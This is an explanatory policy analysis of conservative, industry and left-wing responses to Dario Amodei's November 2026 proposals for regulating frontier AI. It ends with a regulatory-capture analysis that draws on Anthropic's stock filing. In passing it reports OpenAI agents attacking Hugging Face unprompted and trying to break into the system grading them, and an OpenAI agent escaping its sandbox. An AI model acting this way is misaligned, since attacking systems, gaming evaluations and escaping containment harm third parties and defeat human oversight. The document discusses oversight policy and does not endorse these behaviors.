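# Conservative and industry skepticism toward Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals for regulating AI

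## What Amodei proposed and the political setting

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models. On 30 November 2026 he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines proposed US legislation for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It follows *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, which called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Conservatives and parts of the AI industry were skeptical of the November proposals.

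Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up the search for treatments. By 2016 he was also working on the technology's risks. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It listed on the stock market less than two weeks before the November essay appeared, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

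Amodei justifies building a technology he considers dangerous with a theory he calls the Race to the Top. He argues that a leading company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to adopt them, because recruits, customers and journalists come to expect them. His main example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. He concedes that a company influences its rivals most when it is ahead, but that being ahead also means speeding up the field.

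### The September essay

For years Amodei had argued for more work on preventing AI's risks. By September he had concluded that this work could not keep up unless capabilities also advanced more slowly. His word for the remedy is pacing: deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. Companies would go on training models, but would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. (To align a model is to make it pursue the goals its developers intend.)

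Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building the next models, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faulty goals might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

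He also explained why he had not backed calls for a pause dating back to 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models do both, and he believed an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

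The plan had three steps, which did not have to follow one another strictly:

1. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company with access like that of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
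2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so a pact of this kind might need an antitrust waiver, which is legal permission to coordinate.
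3. The United States and other democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they could verify compliance. In the November summary of this step, the United States would at the same time hold the line on export controls, its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Amodei mentioned in passing that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or one firm in it, shapes the rules to serve its own interests.

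### Five principles for a federal law

Amodei's September essay relied largely on commitments and coordination, but in the November essay he asks for binding rules. His reason, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, is that good conduct by most companies does not protect the public if one defects. He still rejects a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the world would lose its benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The essay is an early outline of possible legislation, based on five principles. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes that the rules would bind only companies at or near the frontier.

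Risk assessment, the mildest of the five principles, would require companies to examine and report but give the government no power to stop anything. A company would have to assess each new frontier model when it started training the model and again when it started using it internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment and the company's monitoring and security. The company would also have to publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to the model and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators. Anthropic had long supported such assessments for models on sale. Extending them to internal models matters because, as Parekh notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, a model can misbehave, or a thief can copy it, before any customer has used it.

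Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would have to test and audit frontier models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of human control, and other major risks to national security. If a model presented an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its commercial release. It could also stop the company from training the model or using it internally, so a developer could not escape the rule by keeping a model off the market. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials do not make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." The outline does not define an unacceptable risk.

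Amodei's outline would legally require the embedded evaluators from the September plan. Every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access of an employee, and they would judge for themselves whether its safety practices and risk controls are adequate and work as the company describes. Amodei bases the idea on banking, where supervisors from the regulator sometimes work on a bank's premises. The evaluators' work would be continuous, unlike a test before release. They could inform a decision to block a model, but only the government could make that decision.

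The remaining two principles deal with speed. In a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei describes RSI as a broad range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters training data. At the other end is what he calls full RSI, in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. AI cannot yet do this, but he thinks it may be able to in the near future, and that any company that let it would be acting dangerously.

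There is no clear line between the two ends, so a law against "self-improvement" would be hard to write. Amodei instead proposes a speed limit, a waiting period during which a company may not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. Roughly, the wait would begin when a company finishes a model much stronger than the last one. Researchers could presumably keep using older models in the meantime, since the restriction applies to the new one. After the wait, the company could use the new model in this work too, and if that produced another large advance, the next model would have its own waiting period.

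The delay therefore recurs with each major advance, and its proportional effect is largest when advances come quickly. A 60-day wait could add at most a sixth to a one-year development cycle, but it could double a two-month cycle. This fits the rule's purpose of preventing runaway feedback. The rule would forbid one use of a model, and the other principles would determine whether the company could train or sell it.

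Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. After it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it waits 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security may use the new model from the start, Parekh notes. Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment that might grow longer. He argued that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work immediately on the next generation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

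Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has used its model to estimate how long each version would delay AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. All these figures are highly uncertain, but the estimated delays are weeks or months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

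The last principle, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would govern the rate of progress across the industry. He considers two kinds of law. One would limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development. The other would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that reached one without a corresponding improvement in safety and security. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but prefers thresholds because they give companies an incentive to build safer technology. A company whose safeguards kept up could proceed under thresholds, while a limit on computing power would hold it back along with less careful companies.

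Amodei suggested that new legislation could let an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards match. Parekh reads the principle of matching safeguards to thresholds, together with testing and auditing, as something close to a license to train, under which an agency could stop a training run because a model was too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. He considers this principle the most far-reaching idea in the essay, and one that drew less attention than the speed limit.

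### State law, liability and China

A federal law on AI raises the question of preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. States have so far led AI regulation in the United States. California passed a law on frontier models, SB 53, in 2025, and New York has a similar one. Also in 2025, supporters of preemption tried to bar state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules, and Amodei publicly opposed them.

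Amodei proposed in November that a federal law should "primarily" be a floor rather than a ceiling, and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". The two qualifications leave room for some preemption in unspecified areas. Anthropic's earlier policy statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposed preemption unless Congress enacted a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and would then have limited it to the specific safety functions that the federal law covered. States would have kept their powers over matters such as child safety and consumer protection. The November position favors the states more, since they could exceed federal safety rules in most areas even after Congress had acted.

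Amodei also wants to keep existing tort liability, which lets people claim compensation for harm. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Complying with an AI statute should not protect them from such claims. He also disagrees with people who think liability alone can ensure safety. He wants regulation to prevent harm and lawsuits to remedy the harm that still occurs.

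Amodei wants to slow American companies without giving up their lead over China, so he would combine domestic rules with measures against Chinese access to American technology. These measures include export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a block on remote Chinese use of data centers. Companies would have to protect their algorithmic secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz identifies Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as three bills that Amodei supports for these purposes.

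### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Alongside the proposals, Amodei announced measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law, several of which caused delays. Besides the 14-day wait, the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

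Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models it had already trained until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. This delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

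Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior leads. The company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models to find many of them, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, which Johnson names as the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

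The steps follow evidence that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. The Straits Times reported that METR found earlier in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Amodei hopes to formalize the voluntary measures over time, but for now he presents them as experiments, and Anthropic can change or end them.

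### The White House Accord and the new Congress

On 29 September 2026, two months before Amodei's November essay, AI companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, and that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to do the same. Amodei credits the Accord with advocating industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due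 by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The administration therefore supports outside auditing, and the dispute over Amodei's version is about legally requiring it and about the power to stop a model.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027, after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI and data centers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act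 would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to Amodei's outline. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any of the three would need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought that Republicans had seen the consequences of their inaction and might work with Democrats on AI safety.

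## Who objected, and how cold the reception was

The claim that Amodei's proposals met resistance comes from *National Review*, a conservative magazine. On 1 December, the day after the November essay, Terry (2026) reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" in the one-line summary of her post, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The post itself opens with a description of the essay that names no critic. Terry writes there that Amodei has once again asked the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company, and that he "touted" Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of them. She also quotes his hope, when he founded Anthropic, of reducing the risk from the whole industry's models as well as its own. Her wording is a little skeptical, but it isn't evidence of what anyone else thought.

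The responses themselves are a better test of the reception, but there were few when Terry wrote, only about a day after Amodei.

### The first four days

Libertarian and conservative writers published three critical articles between 30 November and 3 December. Tosin Akintola responded first, in the libertarian magazine Reason, on the afternoon the essay was published. Akintola objected that Amodei would make the government the final judge of which models reach the market, and called the framework anticompetitive. The next morning David Strom wrote about Anthropic's influence on AI regulation for the conservative site HotAir. His headline, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei: Keep It All in the Family* (Strom, 2026), suggests that he sees a closed circle. On 3 December Geoffrey Douglas, an analyst at the conservative Patriot Post, asked in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (The Patriot Post, 2026)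 why officials would judge AI's safety better than the people who build it, and who would gain most from the rules.

Not all conservative coverage was hostile. The *Washington Examiner* ran a news report under the neutral headline *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026). Parks wrote that the proposals could reach a decisive point in the next Congress.

Three opinion pieces are weak evidence of what conservatives think, and even weaker evidence of what everyone outside Anthropic thinks. Akintola, Strom and Douglas do not speak for a party, a company or the White House. Legislators, think tanks and investors had had less than a week to study an outline that leaves its most important terms undefined, so their considered views may be quite different from the first commentary.

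"Chilly" is also vague about what the critics want. People who reject AI regulation altogether want Amodei to drop the proposals. People who distrust him might accept similar rules from someone else. Others find his proposals too weak and want stronger ones. A legislature can also let a proposal die through indifference or deadlock, even if few of its members object. All four attitudes appear in the responses to Amodei's two essays, but among different people, and much of the best-known criticism is of the September essay.

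### OpenAI's response

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was the clearest exception to the cold reception. Hours after Amodei published the November essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026). Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they "echoed those concerns." They did so with their own proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

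*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing any capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. To measure progress, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure the week before and published the company's own scores.

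This is close to the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers, but the two differ on enforcement. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law, and a government able to stop a model. OpenAI's essay is therefore good evidence that a competitor shares the aim of pacing, but much weaker evidence that it would accept his legislation. Altman has asked for government involvement in general terms, telling the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

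OpenAI has a stake in the argument. In September one of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and the company halted training and testing of its strongest models in response. Altman and Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost," and they want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." That combination invites ridicule, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a headline from a satirical newspaper and wished that "someone who could do something about it" existed.

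OpenAI had supported the September essay too. Altman replied to it the day it appeared, and *Pacing the frontier*, by the blogger Reece (2026), quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier." Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Reece thought the exchange was significant because the two executives agree on little.

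Support extended beyond OpenAI's leaders. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favorably in September. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The employees were not speaking for their companies, and they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a particular law. Still, many people who build these systems had wanted some form of pacing before Amodei published either essay. Chipmakers are in a different position because Amodei wants tighter export controls on their products.

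### The White House

President Trump has rejected a slowdown, but he was responding to the September essay. Within two days of its publication, he told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also belittled Amodei and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president," according to Chitwood's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (2026).

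Trump opposes the policy and distrusts the people behind it. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump regards AI as a contest with China that the United States will win by regulating as little as possible. He and his allies also dismissed the executives' worries as overblown or self-serving. A more trusted messenger might overcome Trump's distrust but would not change his mind about regulation.

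In these September remarks, Trump was responding to a general call to slow down, not to the November proposals. His administration has since backed outside audits of AI companies under the White House Accord, but those commitments are voluntary, so they are weak evidence of whether he would sign a law with the power to block a model. Stanton, writing on the day of the November essay, foresaw "a potentially chilly response from the White House," but was referring to a bill from congressional Democrats.

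Trump's position may also have been unusual. Four days before the Accord, Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping. If so, the president's coldness in September was a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. His view still matters more than most people's because he can veto a bill.

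### Republicans in Congress

Republican senators have responded to Amodei's warnings in opposite ways. On 5 October, before Anthropic listed on the stock market, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio criticized Amodei and how he talks about AI, accusing him of an "alarmist approach" and calling his comments "panic-inducing," as Stan reported in *'Panic-inducing'* (2026).

Three days after the September essay, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a populist conservative, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, treats their cooperation as an exception. The SAFE AI Act, the proposal closest to Amodei's outline, likewise has one Republican backer. Some Republicans therefore support binding rules, but it is unclear how far that support extends beyond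 a few legislators. These positions predate the November essay and are not judgments on its five principles.

Most Republicans have been inactive on AI regulation. Stanton writes that the party has followed Trump's lead and done little to create legal guardrails. In mid-September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described agreement on federal AI regulation as "almost unimaginable this year," and Garekar thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. Inaction is hard to distinguish from opposition from the outside, because no bill passes in either case, but inaction can end quickly. An accident or voter anger could push legislators who have never taken a position on AI to act, and they would have less to retract than those who have campaigned against regulating it.

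Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor who thought Republicans might now work with Democrats on AI safety, told Stanton that voters in the midterms had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI." She was describing voters in general. Republican voters may disagree about AI with other voters, and with the senators and columnists on their own side, so the published criticism doesn't show what they think of Amodei's proposals.

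### Critics who favor regulation

Democratic leaders are the most receptive audience for a law of some kind. On 25 November, five days before Amodei's second essay, top Democrats demanded new restrictions after the news site Axios reported on safety alarms inside frontier AI companies. Their reaction supplied the headline for Mills (2026), *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Amodei's outline did not yet exist, so they were not endorsing it, but their demands suggest that political opinion outside Anthropic was not simply cold toward AI regulation.

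Supporting regulation does not mean trusting Amodei, however. In September, writers on the left were suspicious of him for some of the same reasons that conservatives gave later. Karpf (2026), who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and that regulation can change them. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

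Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, went further, suggesting that the real reason for wanting a slowdown could be the two companies' finances and how fast they were spending investors' money. They preferred that the government use existing laws.

The November essay addresses part of this criticism, since binding rules would replace the self-policing that Karpf and Noah feared. The suspicion about motives remains, because Amodei is still the one suggesting what the rules should be. Karpf and Douglas at The Patriot Post share that suspicion, although Karpf wants the government to regulate the industry and Douglas doubts that it is competent to do so.

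Other critics think Amodei has asked for too little. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that on the day his September essay came out, some lawmakers replied that slowing down was not enough and called for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. In November Amodei moved closer to their position on liability, but not on a ban.

Mowshowitz made a related complaint about the November essay itself on 2 December. He calls Anthropic's "top," the standard of safety it hopes its rivals will copy, "woefully inadequate." He thinks the company is racing toward superintelligence to set that standard, which pushes its competitors to race too. Getting them to copy the standard would not justify the race if the standard were too low. He also notes that Amodei himself says a company can influence its rivals from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

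He objects mostly to Anthropic's strategy and is much more favorable to the legal proposals. He strongly agrees with Amodei that regulation should leave tort liability intact and that a federal law should not broadly override state rules. He would limit preemption even more than Amodei would. He would let federal law override state law on ordinary questions such as deepfakes, content labeling and child safety, but on frontier models he would allow this at most narrowly, for the specific things a federal law already covers. He also accepts Amodei's argument that the United States has enough of a lead over China, and enough other ways to restrain it, to take reasonable precautions.

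## Regulation as a commercial advantage: the regulatory capture argument

Douglas asked in The Patriot Post who would gain most from Amodei's rules. Economists have a theory of how firms profit from regulation, and the figures in Anthropic's recent stock market filing make it possible to apply that theory to the question.

### How a firm can profit from a rule

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit," whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. He listed four ways an industry might use the state's power to coerce people, which no firm lawfully has: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or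 in favor of complementary ones), and price-fixing. He expected powerful industries to prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms until little was left for the original ones.

Voters put up with this because each loses too little to notice. Stigler's example was the quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. Each driver lost too little for studying the quotas to be worthwhile, while refiners had a strong incentive to defend them.

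Stigler's evidence came mostly from transport. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms fell from about 21,000 in the mid-1940s to about 16,000 by the end of the 1950s, although road freight grew greatly and thousands of applicants sought licenses every year. Stigler also tested whether economic interests could explain states' weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s. He predicted looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads made mostly long hauls and so competed less with trucks. For four-wheel trucks, all three predictions held, and the three factors together explained about half of the variation among the 48 states. A similar test on occupational licensing went badly, and he admitted that more than half of its coefficients were not statistically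 significant.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper. People now use it both for his idea that an industry obtains the rules it wants and for the narrower case in which a company gains control of the officials who enforce rules it did not want. Stigler's claim was also too sweeping, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. This version fits the argument over AI better, because a law could make AI safer and also protect Anthropic from competition.

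Regulatory capture is often confused with a related idea, that firms can gain by raising their rivals' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a measure that makes its own production more expensive, if the measure hurts competitors so much that the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. An industry-wide wage agreement, for instance, can favor a highly automated company over rivals that employ more people. A firm can benefit in this way without controlling or even involving a regulator.

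Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes coalitions between people who support a regulation on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. Politicians could justify the law with the Baptists' moral argument while also gaining the bootleggers' support. The argument holds even if the Baptists were sincere and the two groups never met. Amodei is unusual because he could fill both roles, since he may sincerely fear AI and also run a company that would profit from restricting it.

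### The argument against Amodei, in steps

The most detailed version of the conservative charge is The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a September column by the commentator Erick Erickson. Erickson says that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of it and concluded that the campaign looked well orchestrated. (A chatbot's agreement with the person prompting it is not much of an admission by the company.) The column predates the November essay. Together with Douglas's question and Akintola's complaint that the framework is anticompetitive, it suggests an argument with this structure:

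1. The rules would impose large costs that are roughly the same for every developer, whatever its size.
2. Anthropic can bear those costs more easily than new companies or developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.
3. The rules would therefore give Anthropic a commercial advantage.
4. Legislators should discount a company's support for rules that would give it such an advantage.

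According to the regulatory capture argument, legislators should discount Amodei's support for his own proposals. Even if the argument is correct, Amodei could be sincere and his proposals could be good.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of revenue from a small developer than from a large one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that audits, evaluators and paperwork cost any regulated developer $10 million a quarter. Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.06 percent of its revenue on compliance. A developer with quarterly revenue of $20 million would spend 50 percent. Erickson makes the same point when he calls audits "fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot."

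The example is exaggerated in one respect, because a young AI company often relies on investors' money, which makes revenue a poor measure of what it can afford. If the company were spending $1 billion a quarter to train a frontier model, compliance would add 1 percent to its costs.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

On 26 October Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US companies must file before selling shares to the public, and it added third-quarter results a week later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose to $17 billion, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of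 $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity it reserves for years.

Anthropic's large net losses are mostly an artifact of accounting. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed the holders rose with the company's value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the company as profitable and puts its cash flow in the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit.

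This weakens one part of Erickson's case. He describes Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that have never made an annual profit, for which a "regulatory moat" would be the cheapest advantage available. But Anthropic has enough money to survive the next year without a moat.

Anthropic's longer-term position is more precarious. Nolan reports spending commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is six times the money available and about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), only $70 billion falls due within 12 months, but the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Anthropic can meet these obligations only if it keeps growing for years, and competition has already led to lower prices and discounts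 that took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Karpf noted in September that the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in this position has a strong interest in facing fewer rivals, so the critics are right that a commercial motive exists, but that doesn't show that these particular rules would serve it.

### Would small developers have to comply?

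Erickson predicts that if Congress bases federal approval on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not." If "clearing" means passing the review, he may be right about a startup with a very large model. But a threshold based on size would exempt developers of smaller models, including most startups. Amodei's outline, as Parekh describes it, applies only to companies at or near the frontier. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model would pay nothing, and the 50 percent in the illustration would fall to zero.

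The exemption's value depends on how it is defined. A threshold set relative to the best current models rises as they improve, but more developers cross a fixed computing threshold each year as chips improve and budgets grow. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar," objected to Anthropic's leaked draft bill on this ground. He warned that its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic used in training, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they were limited to true frontier companies. The November outline is aimed at those companies, but it doesn't give a numerical threshold.

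That leaves the few companies trying to catch up to the frontier. For them, the price of computing power is a far greater obstacle than the price of an audit. Anthropic's commitments give some idea of what competing costs, and a rival that can raise tens of billions of dollars for data centers can also hire compliance staff. The claim about fixed costs is therefore arithmetically correct but matters little for the developers the rules would cover.

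A better version of the objection is about the power to refuse permission. Stigler's airlines were protected by an agency that could refuse new carriers, rather than by expensive paperwork. The testing and threshold rules would likewise let an agency stop a company from training a model at all, however well funded the company was. But existing truckers could keep operating under a grandfather clause when federal licensing began, whereas under Amodei's outline Anthropic would have to satisfy the agency again for each new frontier model. An established company would still have advantages, including experienced staff and a working relationship with the officials. Its advantage would be larger if legislators exempted models already in use.

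A rule that safeguards must match capabilities might be impossible for open-weight developers to satisfy at some level of capability, however much they spent. Anthropic can watch how customers use Claude, add safeguards and withdraw a model that proves dangerous, but a developer that has published its weights cannot do any of this for the copies other people hold. Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed and says that its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. By Erickson's account, Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so fixed costs are no threat to it. But a law that effectively required closed weights at the frontier would remove a cheap alternative to Anthropic's products. This is probably the most plausible way Anthropic could gain, though it depends on details that Amodei has not settled. A legislator might still want such a law if published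 weights at that level were dangerous enough.

### Who would lose most from a speed limit?

The speed limit delays developers, and delay is more expensive for a large company than any audit fee. If the delay reduced Anthropic's quarterly revenue by 1 percent, the company would lose $170 million, 17 times the compliance cost in the illustration.

Anthropic could also lose its lead, depending on which models have to wait. Suppose Anthropic finishes a much stronger model on day 0, a rival finishes an equally strong one on day 60, and the law requires a 90-day wait. If each company must wait after any large improvement on its own previous model, Anthropic can use its model to build the next one from day 90 and the rival can do the same from day 150, so Anthropic keeps its 60-day lead. But if only models that advance the whole industry's frontier have to wait, the rival can start on day 60, a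 month before Anthropic, because Anthropic's model had already reached that level. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule applies to a model that "advances the frontier," which could be read either way. The proposed law refers to significantly greater capabilities without specifying what they should be compared with.

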